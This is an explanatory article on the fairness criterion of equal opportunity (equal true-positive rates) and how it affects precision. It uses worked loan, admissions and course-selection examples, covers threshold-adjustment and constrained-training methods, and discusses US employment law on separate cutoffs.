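# Equal opportunity and precision: how requiring equal true-positive rates changes who is selected and how often selection is right

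## Selection, precision and the true-positive rate

Equal opportunity is a fairness requirement for selecting people based on predictions, as when a bank lends to applicants it expects to repay or a public agency offers help to people it expects to need it. Some of these predictions are wrong. Equal opportunity requires that people who truly would repay, or truly do need help, have the same chance of selection in every demographic group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the requirement under this name in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, as a correction to the output of a trained model.

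Selectors usually aim instead to be right as often as possible about the people they pick. The *precision* of a selection is the share of selected people who turn out to have the quality sought. Imposing equal opportunity can lower precision, sometimes by a lot and sometimes hardly at all. The argument over when it does so relies on a few definitions, all based on counting people.

### The four counts

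*Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) gives a made-up example in which 100 people apply for a loan, 60 from an orange group and 40 from a blue group. If everyone received a loan, 40 of the orange applicants and 20 of the blue applicants would repay on time. The lender doesn't know in advance who they are, so it relies only on a model's predictions and lends to the 48 applicants predicted to repay, 36 of them orange and 12 blue.

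A person is a *positive* if they have the quality the selector is looking for, which here is the disposition to repay a loan, whether or not they get one. Everyone falls into one of four groups. A true positive would repay and gets the loan. A false positive gets the loan and defaults. A false negative would have repaid but is refused, and a true negative would have defaulted and is refused.

| | Orange | Blue | Everyone |
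|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| False positives | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| False negatives | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| True negatives | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Base rate | 40/60 = 0.67 | 20/40 = 0.50 | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| Precision | 28/36 = 0.78 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 36/48 = 0.75 |
| True-positive rate | 28/40 = 0.70 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 36/60 = 0.60 |
| False-positive rate | 8/20 = 0.40 | 4/20 = 0.20 | 12/40 = 0.30 |

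The *base rate* is the share of a group who are positives. *Precision*, which statisticians also call positive predictive value, is true positives divided by everyone selected. The *true-positive rate* (TPR, or recall) is true positives divided by all positives, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is false positives divided by all non-positives. (Garg and colleagues' text gives the two groups' false-positive rates the wrong way round; the figures here follow from their counts.)

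Precision and the true-positive rate have the same numerator, but precision is a fraction of the people selected, while the true-positive rate is a fraction of the people who deserved selection. Precision is written P(positive | selected) and the true-positive rate P(selected | positive), where the bar means "given that". In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan get from one family of measures to the other by swapping the event and the condition. A lender can calculate its precision from its own records, but it has to estimate its true-positive rate because it never learns which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

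### High on one measure, low on the other

An admissions example in *Fairness*, a page from Google's machine-learning course, shows how far precision and the true-positive rate can differ. The majority group has 80 candidates, of whom 35 are qualified, and the minority group has 20, of whom 15 are qualified. The college admits 14 qualified candidates from the majority, 6 from the minority, and nobody unqualified, so precision is 100%. The true-positive rate is 40% in both groups, so equal opportunity holds, but the college rejects 30 qualified candidates. Admitting all 100 candidates would also satisfy equal opportunity, with a true-positive rate of 100% and a precision of 50%.

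So equal opportunity sets no minimum for precision. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine learning fairness notions*, give the extreme example of an employer who hires one of two qualified women, one of two qualified men, and 94 unqualified men. The true-positive rate is one half for each sex, but precision is 100% for women and about 1% for men.

How much that matters depends on how much harm a mistaken selection does. Every unqualified hire costs an employer money. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) studies public screening programmes, using long-term unemployment among German jobseekers as its case. The paper measures success only by the true-positive rate, the share of people in need whom the programme finds. It treats a false positive as harmless, though it still uses up a place.

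### Scores, thresholds, calibration and capacity

Most selectors start from a *score*, a number that ranks people by how likely they are to be positives, and pick everyone above some *threshold*. American credit scores run from 300 to 850, and 620 is a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. Raising the threshold generally improves precision, because the lender rejects the applicants it considers least likely to repay, but lowers the true-positive rate, because some of them would have repaid. A selector can use one threshold for everyone or a separate one for each group, and separate thresholds are the usual way to meet equal opportunity.

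A score is *calibrated* if, within each group, it equals the frequency of the outcome it predicts. For example, 70% of orange applicants with a score of 0.7 repay, and so do 70% of blue applicants with that score. Garg and colleagues distinguish a looser version, in which applicants with equal scores repay at equal rates across groups, but the score need not equal that rate. Relabelling the scores turns the looser version into the stricter one. Scores can be nearly calibrated without any fairness step. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a standard model without one to predict income from US census data, and its scores were very close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups.

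If a score is calibrated, the precision of a selection is the average score of the people selected, give or take chance. A calibrated score and a single threshold can therefore produce unequal precision when two groups' scores are distributed differently above the threshold. For example, the threshold might be 0.5, with everyone above it scoring either 0.6 or 0.9. If the selected people in one group divide evenly between the two scores, their precision is 0.75. If nine in ten of those selected in the other group score 0.6, their precision is 0.63. Hardt and colleagues make this point in general terms, as do several later papers.

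*Capacity*, written k, is the number of places when that number is fixed. It is often small relative to the population. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, studied predictions of student success at an Ontario college where advisers can realistically reach only about 8 to 25% of students. Capacity also limits how high the true-positive rate and precision can be. An agency that wants to find the poorest 5% of a population but can screen only 1% will find at most a fifth of them, however good its predictions. If it screens 10%, at most half of those screened can be among the poorest 5%.

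When a selector fills a fixed number of places, k, overall precision and the overall true-positive rate rise and fall together. Precision is the number of true positives divided by k, and the true-positive rate is the same number divided by the total number of positives. Both denominators are fixed. In the loan example, replacing one defaulter with one repayer raises overall precision by 1/48 and the overall true-positive rate by 1/60. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) prove more broadly that when all places are in use, minimising any standard measure of yes-or-no error is the same as maximising the number of true positives. A selector who maximises overall precision therefore also maximises the overall true-positive rate. Equal opportunity adds a condition on how the true positives divide between groups.

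### Equal opportunity and its neighbours

In symbols, equal opportunity is the condition

P(selected | positive, group A) = P(selected | positive, group B).

The lender in the example violates equal opportunity, since 70% of orange repayers get a loan and only 40% of blue repayers do. The condition does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default.

*Equalized odds* is stricter than equal opportunity because it requires both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate to be equal across groups. *Demographic parity* requires the selector to pick the same share of each group, counting both positives and negatives. *Predictive parity* requires equal precision. In hiring, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), this means that the people hired from each group have the same distribution of outcomes.

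Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) found in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that most of these ideas appeared in the literature on educational and employment tests before they were used in machine learning. Cole proposed equal true-positive rates in 1973. Linn described equal precision in the same year, without advocating it, and Petersen and Novick considered equalized odds in 1976.

Hardt and colleagues preferred equal opportunity to demographic parity partly because equal opportunity allows a perfect predictor to be used. A lender who knew exactly who would repay could lend to all of those people and nobody else, with a true-positive rate of 100% in every group and perfect precision. Demographic parity forbids this whenever base rates differ, because the lender would select a larger share of one group. The college in Google's example also fails demographic parity, since it admits 17.5% of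 majority candidates and 30% of minority candidates. Equal opportunity can therefore conflict with precision only when prediction is imperfect or something else keeps the selector from acting on what it knows.

### Which outcome is the positive one

All of this depends on which outcome is labelled "positive", and authors follow different conventions. Hardt and colleagues treat the advantaged outcome, such as repaying a loan, as positive. Researchers who predict loan defaults often label default as positive, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that this swaps false positives and false negatives. In the insurance example in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021), a positive is a fraudulent claim. Equal opportunity then means that the insurer catches the same share of fraudulent claims from men as from women, but it does not protect honest claimants. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend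 comparing false-positive rates instead when the positive outcome is bad for the person, as in predicting whom to fire.

For the same model and students at the Ontario college, the gap in true-positive rates changes size and direction depending on which outcome counts as positive. McConvey and colleagues built a replica of the college's early-warning model and counted "predicted to succeed" as positive, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts. After calibration, the model correctly predicted success for 92.1% of the domestic students who succeeded and 98.1% of the international ones, a gap of six points in favour of international students. If "needs help" is the positive outcome instead, the true-positive rate is the share of unsuccessful students whom the model flags. From their figures, that is about 56% for domestic students and 44% for international ones,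 a gap of about 12 points in favour of domestic students.

### Two questions about precision

Equal opportunity could hurt precision overall or in one group relative to another. Overall precision is the share of everyone selected who turn out to be positives, and the question is whether equal opportunity lowers it. The group question is whether precision is lower among the people selected from one group than among those selected from another. For the lender above, overall precision is 0.75, and precision is 0.78 in one group and 0.67 in the other.

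An identity ties the comparison between groups to the other rates. With b for a group's base rate,

precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR).

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the same relation in a form that gives the false-positive rate. She used it to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In her data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. COMPAS had roughly equal precision for the two groups, and with base rates that far apart, its false-positive and false-negative rates could not both be equal across the groups as well.

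The identity also implies that groups with equal error rates can differ in precision. If the orange and blue groups both have a true-positive rate of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.30, which satisfies equalized odds, precision is 0.80 for orange and 0.67 for blue. When base rates differ, equalized odds always makes precision unequal unless there are no true positives or no false positives. Equal opportunity alone does not constrain the false-positive rates, so equal precision remains possible, as Garg and colleagues point out.

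Overall precision can change separately from the precision gap between groups, as a few more invented counts show. Keep the hundred applicants and the 48 loans. If the loans went to 24 orange and 12 blue repayers, plus the same 8 orange and 4 blue defaulters as before, the true-positive rate would be 0.60 and precision 0.75 in both groups. Equal opportunity would have closed the precision gap without lowering overall precision. With 20 orange and 10 blue repayers and 12 orange and 6 blue defaulters, equal opportunity holds and precision is again equal across the groups, but it falls to 0.63 and the lender has six more bad loans. With 22 orange and 11 blue repayers and 7 orange and 8 blue defaulters, overall precision is 0.69 and the gap is wider than at the start, with precision of 0.76 for orange and 0.58 for blue. How well a real lender's scores separate repayers from defaulters within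 each group determines which of these outcomes it can reach.

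## How the constraint is written and imposed

Before setting a separate cutoff for each group, a selector has to decide how close the two groups' true-positive rates must be and what goal to pursue within that limit.

### Exact, approximate and ratio forms

The strictest version requires TPR_A = TPR_B exactly. A rule built from a finite sample almost never achieves this in the wider population, as Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, point out. Like many others, they allow a small gap:

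|TPR_A − TPR_B| ≤ ε.

They write the condition in terms of the share of positives the selector misses. This share is one minus the true-positive rate, so the gap between groups is the same size with either measure.

Another version requires the lower true-positive rate to be at least some fraction of the higher one, such as 80%. The 80% figure comes from a rule of thumb in American employment guidance, but that rule compares selection rates among all applicants, whereas true-positive rates cover only the qualified ones.

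A selection rule can do well on the gap but badly on the ratio. The lender in the loan example, with true-positive rates of 0.70 and 0.40, does badly on both (the gap is 0.30 and the ratio is 0.57). But a programme with very few places might reach 5% of the needy people in one group and 2% in the other. The gap of 0.03 would pass with ε = 0.05, although a needy person in the first group is two and a half times as likely to get help. When places are scarce, a fixed ε can therefore put almost no constraint on selection.

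### The optimisation problem

Since selecting nobody or everybody satisfies the constraint, it is only half of a problem whose other half is a loss to minimise:

minimise the expected loss, subject to |TPR_A − TPR_B| ≤ ε.

The loss gives each kind of mistake a weight, c_FP for a false positive and c_FN for a false negative. If the score is calibrated and there is no constraint, the best rule selects everyone whose score is above c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN). For example, a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it forgoes by refusing someone who would have repaid should lend to applicants who score above 0.8.

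To add the constraint, put a price λ on the gap and raise λ until the gap is small enough. If group A starts with the higher true-positive rate, the cutoffs become

t_A = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN − λ/π_A)

t_B = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN + λ/π_B),

where π_A is the share of the whole population who are positives in group A, and π_B the same for group B. The price works like a bonus for each positive found in group B and a deduction for each one found in group A. That is why the solution has two cutoffs, one higher than before and one lower.

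Precision is not a loss of this kind unless the number of places is fixed, because its denominator otherwise changes with the rule.

### Reading the cutoffs off two curves

Hardt and colleagues proposed a procedure that finds these cutoffs without requiring the value of λ or retraining the model. It sets the cutoffs using past records of each person's score, group and outcome, then applies them to new people using only their score and group.

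In an example from Fan and colleagues, two groups of equal size take a test, and half of each group is qualified. In both groups, qualified people average 4 points and unqualified people average 0. Scores vary less around those averages in group A (a standard deviation of 1) than in group B (a standard deviation of 3), so the test distinguishes qualified from unqualified people much better in A. A single cutoff of 2 makes the fewest mistakes, misjudging 13.8% of candidates, but it selects 98% of the qualified people in A and only 75% of those in B.

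The adjustment has four steps:

1. For each group, slide the cutoff from the highest score to the lowest, and at each position plot the true-positive rate (vertical) against the false-positive rate (horizontal). The result is the group's ROC curve, short for receiver operating characteristic.
2. Pick one height, which is a true-positive rate for both groups to share.
3. Find the point at that height on each curve and read off the cutoff that produced it.
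4. Work out the expected loss for that pair of cutoffs, then try other heights and keep the one with the lowest loss.

Applied to the example, with both kinds of mistake equally costly, the search looks like this:

| Shared true-positive rate | Cutoff in A | Cutoff in B | False-positive rate in A | False-positive rate in B | Candidates misjudged | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
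| 0.70 | 3.48 | 2.43 | under 0.001 | 0.21 | 20.2% | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 3.16 | 1.48 | 0.001 | 0.31 | 17.8% | 0.84 |
| 0.88 | 2.83 | 0.48 | 0.002 | 0.44 | 17.0% | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 2.36 | −0.93 | 0.009 | 0.62 | 18.3% | 0.75 |

Hardt and colleagues show that the best achievable loss is a convex function of the height, and it falls and then rises as the height increases. A computer can therefore find the minimum by comparing the loss at two heights, discarding the part of the range that cannot contain the minimum, and repeating.

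The best height here is about 0.88. At that height, the selector admits a candidate from A only if the chance that they are qualified is above 96%, and a candidate from B if it is above 34%. Precision is 0.80, down from 0.86 with the single cutoff. A height of 0.70 raises precision to 0.87, higher than with no constraint, but the selector then picks fewer people and misses 30% of the qualified ones. Comparisons of precision mean little unless the number selected stays the same. If the selector picks half of all candidates, as it does with the single cutoff, equal opportunity lowers precision from 0.86 to 0.83.

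When the number of places is fixed, the selector doesn't need to search for the shared true-positive rate with the lowest loss, because the rate is whichever one fills the places. Some public programmes find it by ranking people by within-group recall and selecting from the top until the places are full.

### When a lottery is needed

If the score is continuous, each ROC curve passes through every true-positive rate, so some cutoff always gives the chosen rate exactly, and equal opportunity needs no randomness.

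Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because the false-positive rates must match too, so both groups must be at the same point on the ROC graph. The two groups' curves may meet only at the corners, where the selector picks nobody or everybody. To match the groups elsewhere, the selector sets two cutoffs for one group, accepts everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and draws lots for those in between. This puts the group at a point below its own curve, where the other group can match it.

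So under equalized odds, the group with the worst predictions limits performance for everyone. In the test example, A's curve is above B's at every point between the corners, so the selector can do no better than judge A's candidates as inaccurately as B's. It then misjudges 25% of candidates, compared with 17% under equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues present this as an incentive to improve predictions for the group the selector predicts worst, since doing so can recover the loss.

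Equal opportunity can also require random selection if the model gives only a yes or a no, or a score with few distinct values. Suppose the lender in the loan example has only the model's yes or no. To raise the true-positive rate for blue applicants from 0.40 to 0.70, it would have to lend to a random half of the blue applicants it had refused. On average that adds six repayers and eight defaulters, and overall precision drops from 0.75 to 0.68. It could instead refuse three in seven of the approved orange applicants at random. Precision would then be 0.74, but twelve orange repayers would lose their loans without any more blue applicants getting one. A lender with a detailed score could do better by lending to the refused applicants with the highest scores.

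### Why adjusting the score can be enough

Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained from the start to be fair cannot beat one corrected afterwards if the corrected model's score is the best possible one, meaning the true probability that a person is a positive given all their features and their group. In that case, the best equal-opportunity rule based on those features needs only the score and the group.

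Any rule that meets the constraint can be replaced by one that uses only score and group and has the same loss. For each candidate, the new rule draws at random another person with the same score and group, and gives the candidate whatever decision the original rule would give that person. People with the same score and group are equally likely to be positives, so the new rule has the same error rates in each group as the original, and therefore the same loss.

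Real scores are only estimates of the ideal score. If the loss is at most 1 per person, adjusting a real score gives a rule whose expected loss exceeds that of the best constrained rule by at most 2√2 × d. Here d is the distance between the ROC curves of the real and ideal scores, measured as the largest difference, over all cutoffs, groups and outcomes, in the share of people each score puts above the cutoff. With d = 0.02, the excess is at most 0.057. Both results compare constrained rules with each other, so neither limits how much worse the best constrained rule is than the best unconstrained one. Both also assume that the selector may use group membership when deciding.

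### Building the constraint into training

Many methods act earlier, on the training data or during training. Some change the data, for instance by relabelling some rejected members of the disadvantaged group as accepted. Others give some people more weight. The cutoff formulas above show that reweighting for equal opportunity would give more weight to positives in the group with the lower true-positive rate and less to positives in the other group.

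A penalty method adds the gap in true-positive rates, multiplied by λ, to the quantity that training minimises, and the modeller tunes λ by trial. A true-positive rate changes only when someone's score crosses the cutoff and is flat otherwise, so a training algorithm that follows slopes cannot use it. Developers therefore substitute a smoother measure, such as the correlation between group and prediction, but the substitute can fail. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, applied a method of this type, designed to equalise selection rates, to records of credit-card default. Accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and the selection rates were slightly further apart than before.

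In constrained learning, the developer sets the permitted gap directly and the algorithm finds λ. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2023) describes a typical loop. The algorithm trains the model with λ fixed, then checks the constraint. It raises λ if the model violates the constraint, or lowers λ if the model satisfies it by a margin, and trains again.

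### Too few positives

All these methods use estimated true-positive rates, and only positives count towards the estimates. The loan example has 40 orange repayers and 20 blue repayers, so the measured gap of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.13 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.04 to 0.56. With 2,500 positives in each group, the standard error would be at most about 0.014, but if one person in twenty is a positive, this would require records on 50,000 people per group.

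Optimisation makes the problem worse. If the constraint reduces accuracy at all, the algorithm chooses a model at the permitted limit on the training data, and whether that model exceeds the limit in the population is then a matter of chance. Xue and colleagues prove that in large samples such a model violates the constraint in the population about half the time. More data makes the violations smaller but not less frequent.

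To be 95% sure of meeting a limit, the modeller can add a safety margin by requiring the measured gap plus 1.64 standard errors to stay below the limit. This margin is hard to optimise directly, so Xue and colleagues use a nearly equivalent requirement, that the constraint hold for every data distribution close to the observed sample. Either way, the modeller aims for a gap smaller than the limit and accepts a higher loss.

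### Capping the false positives as well

A bank may care less about its total number of mistakes than about its exposure to default. Fan and colleagues write the problem for such a selector as

minimise the share of positives missed, subject to FPR ≤ α and |TPR_A − TPR_B| ≤ ε.

The name Neyman-Pearson comes from the theory of statistical tests, where statisticians usually cap one kind of error and minimise the other. Fan and colleagues prove that, if scores are continuous, some pair of cutoffs always satisfies both limits, and that the best rule has this form.

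In the test example, suppose the selector may accept at most 10% of unqualified candidates. The best single cutoff is then 2.56, which misses 19.5% of qualified candidates and leaves a gap of 0.24 between the groups' true-positive rates. Limiting the gap to 0.10 moves the cutoffs to 3.20 in A and 2.53 in B, and the share missed rises to 26.2%. Group A's true-positive rate falls from 0.93 to 0.79, while B's rises by less than half a percentage point. The cap on false positives leaves hardly any room to accept more people from B, so the gap narrows almost entirely because the selector rejects more qualified people from A. Precision falls only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.88.

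However, capping the false-positive rate does not guarantee good precision. Fan and colleagues show that their best rule stays the same when positives become rarer, as long as the groups' shares of positives and of non-positives and their score distributions do not change. Precision still falls. If 5% of candidates were qualified instead of 50%, the same two cutoffs would give a precision of 0.28.

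Fan and colleagues train the score on half of the records and choose the cutoffs from the other half, so that each limit holds with high probability. Being 95% sure that the false-positive rate is below 5% requires at least 59 held-out non-positives in each group.

### Rules that may not see the group

Separate cutoffs require the selector to know each person's group and act on it, which the law or the selector's own policy may forbid. Deleting the group from the data does not equalise the true-positive rates. It also does not make a rule fair, because other features often reveal the group.

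A compromise is to use group membership in training but withhold it from the finished model. Lipton and colleagues call such methods disparate learning processes and argue that they still use group membership indirectly, which is worse than using it directly. Because group membership is not an input, the model gives higher scores for traits that are common in the disadvantaged group.

They illustrate this with simulated hiring records in which past hiring depended only on work experience, not hair length, and women had less experience. An ordinary model selected women at 26% of the rate for men and matched 96% of past decisions. The group-blind method roughly equalised the selection rates by favouring long hair, but matched only 74% of past decisions. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience, whom the ordinary model would have selected, and accepted long-haired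 men with less experience.

The same thing happened, on a smaller scale, with records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme. The real admission rates for men and women were almost equal, so Lipton and colleagues created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women to rejections. The group-blind method switched 43 applicants from admission to rejection, including five women whose other characteristics resembled those of male applicants. Separate cutoffs made admission rates slightly more equal at the same accuracy, and nearly equal while lowering accuracy by less than one further percentage point.

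*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds an objection about incentives. In graduate admissions, a group-blind method of this kind favours applicants to subfields that more women have chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, and penalises applicants to machine learning, including women.

These experiments equalised selection rates, and Lipton and colleagues state that their results do not directly apply to equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues show that the best equal-opportunity rule uses both the score and the group, so a rule without access to the group can do no better. How much worse such a rule does in practice depends on the data, and the hiring and admissions experiments do not measure that for true-positive rates.

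### American law on separate cutoffs

For employment tests, US law prohibits the most direct method. Section 703(l) of the Civil Rights Act, added by section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and published in EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, makes it unlawful to adjust the scores of, or "use different cutoff scores for", employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Even if a model's score is not a "test", section 703(m) generally makes an employment practice unlawful if one of those characteristics was a motivating factor.

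Under section 703(k) of the same statute, an employer can also be liable for a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others, unless the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Supreme Court established this doctrine, known as disparate impact, in 1971, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. Employers thus had a legal reason to reduce group differences in hiring but could not use separate cutoffs to do it.

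In 2026 the federal government weakened the first of these pressures. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as currently interpreted and applied, particularly by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. On 30 June the EEOC rescinded two guidance documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's bulletin *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). It also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

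The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims over disparate impact, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. The ban on separate cutoffs therefore remains, so an American employer that wants equal true-positive rates has to find tests that miss fewer qualified people in the disadvantaged group, or combine several tests under a rule that ignores group membership.

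## Why separate thresholds lower precision

If scores are calibrated, selecting someone who scores 0.7 adds 0.7 true positives on average. For a selector with k places to fill, expected precision is the sum of the selected people's scores divided by k. Expected precision is therefore highest when the selector takes the k highest-scoring people regardless of group, which means applying one threshold to everyone.

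Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove this for pretrial detention, where a positive is a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released. They count each detention as a harm equal to a fixed number c of violent crimes, and show that the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least c. If the number of detentions is fixed instead, the best rule is still a single risk threshold, because each value of c corresponds to one detention rate.

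Now let the selector raise the threshold in group A and lower it in group B while still filling k places. Everyone who loses a place scored at or above the old threshold, and everyone who gains one scored at or below it. Pairing these people off gives a series of swaps, and

loss of precision = (sum over all swaps of the score of the person removed minus the score of the person added) / k.

No term in the sum can be negative, so with a calibrated score and a fixed k, separate thresholds never raise expected precision. How much they lower it depends on the number of swaps needed to equalise the true-positive rates and the difference between the two scores in each swap.

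Within each group, the selector should still take the highest scores. Suppose it passes over someone in group B who scores 0.7 and instead takes two people who score 0.35 each. Either choice adds 0.7 expected true positives, so B's true-positive rate is the same, but the pair uses an extra place and adds 1.3 expected false positives instead of 0.3. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that the best rule for equal false-positive rates also sets a threshold for each group.

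### An example with 100 places

Suppose a training course has 100 places. A positive is an applicant who would pass. Group A has 80 applicants with a 0.8 chance of passing and 80 with a 0.4 chance, so it contains 96 positives on average (64 + 32). Group B has 20 applicants with a 0.8 chance and 80 with a 0.4 chance, so it contains 48 on average (16 + 32).

| Selection | Places | From A | From B | True positives | Precision | TPR in A | TPR in B |
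|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 80% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Equal opportunity, same number of places | 100 | 60 | 40 | 72 | 72% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal opportunity, fewer from A | 60 | 40 | 20 | 48 | 80% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Equal opportunity, more from B | 140 | 80 | 60 | 96 | 68.6% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

With a common threshold, the course admits everyone with a 0.8 chance of passing and nobody with a 0.4 chance. An applicant from A who would pass is then twice as likely to get in as one from B. To equalise the true-positive rates without adding places, the course has to admit 60 people from A and 40 from B. Twenty A applicants at 0.8 lose their places to twenty B applicants at 0.4. Each swap reduces the expected number of true positives by 0.4, so the twenty swaps reduce it by 8, and precision falls from 80% to 72%.

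Under equal opportunity, group A loses 16 true positives and group B gains only 8. Precision, which was 80% in both groups under the common threshold, stays at 80% in A but falls to 60% in B.

### More places or fewer

If the course can change its size, it has other ways to comply. It could keep the 20 people from B and cut A to 40, chosen at random from the 80 with a 0.8 chance of passing. Precision stays at 80%, but the number of people admitted who would pass falls from 80 to 48. Or it could keep all 80 from A and take 60 from B, which raises that number to 96 but lowers precision to 68.6%.

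Equal opportunity lowers this course's precision by 8 points, 11.4 points or not at all, depending on what the course holds fixed. The 11.4-point fall would also happen without a fairness requirement if the course grew to 140 places, because it would run out of applicants at 0.8 and have to take 40 at 0.4, which would bring precision to 68.6%. With 60 places and no fairness requirement, precision would be 80%. At both sizes, equal opportunity doesn't lower precision, because the course can equalise the true-positive rates by choosing among people with the same score. In between, the requirement reduces the number of true positives by 4 at 80 places, 8 at 100 and 4 at 120.

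A selector without a fixed capacity will choose how to equalize true-positive rates according to how much it loses from its mistakes. Suppose it loses as much from each false positive as it gains from each true positive. The common threshold is worth 60 units (80 minus 20), and the best way to equalize the rates is to take more people from B, which is worth 52. If it loses twice as much from each false positive, the common threshold is worth 40, and the best way to equalize the rates is to take fewer people from A, which is worth 24. The better option changes when the loss from a false positive is one and a half times the gain from a true positive. A cautious lender may therefore comply by refusing people who would have repaid, and still be able to report that equal opportunity left its precision unchanged.

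### Equal standards and equal averages

Under a common threshold, the least promising person selected has the same chance of being a positive in each group. But true-positive rates and precision are averages over everyone above the threshold, so they depend on how each group's scores are spread. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. In the course example, half of A's applicants score 0.8 but only a fifth of B's do, so the same threshold selects two thirds of A's positives and one third of B's.

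Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. Two groups with different base rates always have different distributions of true risk, whatever features the selector uses, because the average risk in a group is its base rate. Their error rates will therefore usually differ under any common threshold. Nor can the threshold a group faced be inferred from precision alone, because low precision may result from a lower threshold or only from a lower base rate.

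They also object to how equalising the averages changes who is selected at the margin. In the course example, requiring equal opportunity means rejecting 20 people from A with a 0.8 chance of passing and admitting 20 from B with a 0.4 chance.

The objection describes the swaps correctly, but the common threshold also treats people who would pass differently across groups. Two thirds of B's positives (32 of 48) score 0.4, the same as many people who would fail, and the common threshold excludes all of them. Only one third of A's positives score 0.4. The common threshold treats people with equal scores equally, while equal opportunity gives people who would pass an equal chance across groups. With these scores and 100 places, the only rule that does both is a lottery that gives all 260 applicants the same chance, and its precision would be about 55%.

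### Why small adjustments cost little

The swaps in the course example lower precision a lot because nobody scores between 0.4 and 0.8. Most real scores take many values, so a selector that moves its thresholds slightly swaps people who are almost equally likely to be positives.

Let n_A be the number of people in group A per unit of probability around the threshold, and n_B the same for group B. If n_A is 1,000, for example, about 10 people in A score between 0.50 and 0.51. The loss from swapping m people then follows in three steps:

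1. Removing the m lowest-scoring selected people from A raises its threshold by m/n_A. On average, these people scored m/(2n_A) above the old threshold.
2. Adding the m highest-scoring rejected people from B lowers its threshold by m/n_B. On average, they scored m/(2n_B) below the old threshold.
3. The average difference in a swap is the sum of those two amounts, and there are m swaps.

So

true positives lost ≈ (m²/2) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B).

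With m = 20 swaps and 1,000 people per unit of probability in each group, the loss is 0.4 of a true positive. In the training course, the same number of swaps lost 8 true positives. The first swap reduces the total by almost nothing, and each later one reduces it by slightly more than the one before, so the loss grows with the square of m. Forty swaps lose 1.6 true positives, and 200 lose about 40.

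In a larger invented example, group A has 1,000 people with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and group B has 800 with scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.8. A common threshold of 0.5 selects 500 people from A and 300 from B, with a precision of 71.3% and true-positive rates of 75% in A and 61% in B. Moving the thresholds to 0.556 in A and 0.444 in B closes this 14-point gap by bringing both rates to 69%. About 56 people from B replace the same number from A, and the selection loses about 3 of its 570 true positives, so precision falls by 0.4 of a percentage point, to 70.9%.

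Closing half of that gap takes about half as many swaps and loses a quarter as many true positives, or 0.8 of one. In the expanded 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, first released in 2018, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues argue that requiring equal error rates typically produces policies that are worse than some available alternative by every reasonable weighing of the policymaker's goals. They add that the spirit of the criticism also applies when the constraint is only approximate. The swap argument supports them on the direction of the effect, since a binding constraint never improves precision. But with a smooth score, an approximate constraint can remove much of the gap with a small part of the loss in true positives, which weakens the case against approximate constraints.

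By the same formula, if group B has only 100 people per unit of probability near the threshold, 20 swaps lose 2.2 true positives instead of 0.4, because the selector has to go further down B's list to find 20 people. The loss is larger when a group is small, the score has few distinct values or the gap in true-positive rates is wide. It can become extreme when the selector has much better information about one group than the other. When many people score close to the threshold and the gap is modest, the formula gives losses near zero, which matches the results of tests on public programmes.

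### When nothing is lost

Equal opportunity does not lower precision if a common threshold already gives equal true-positive rates. Equal base rates do not guarantee this. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulate two groups with the same average risk, one of which has more people at the high end. Using a single threshold leads to more detentions in that group and a higher false-positive rate. True-positive rates can also differ. Suppose half of one group scores 0.9 and half 0.1, while half of another scores 0.6 and half 0.4. Both have a base rate of 50%, but a threshold of 0.5 gives a true-positive rate of 90% in the first group and 60% in the second.

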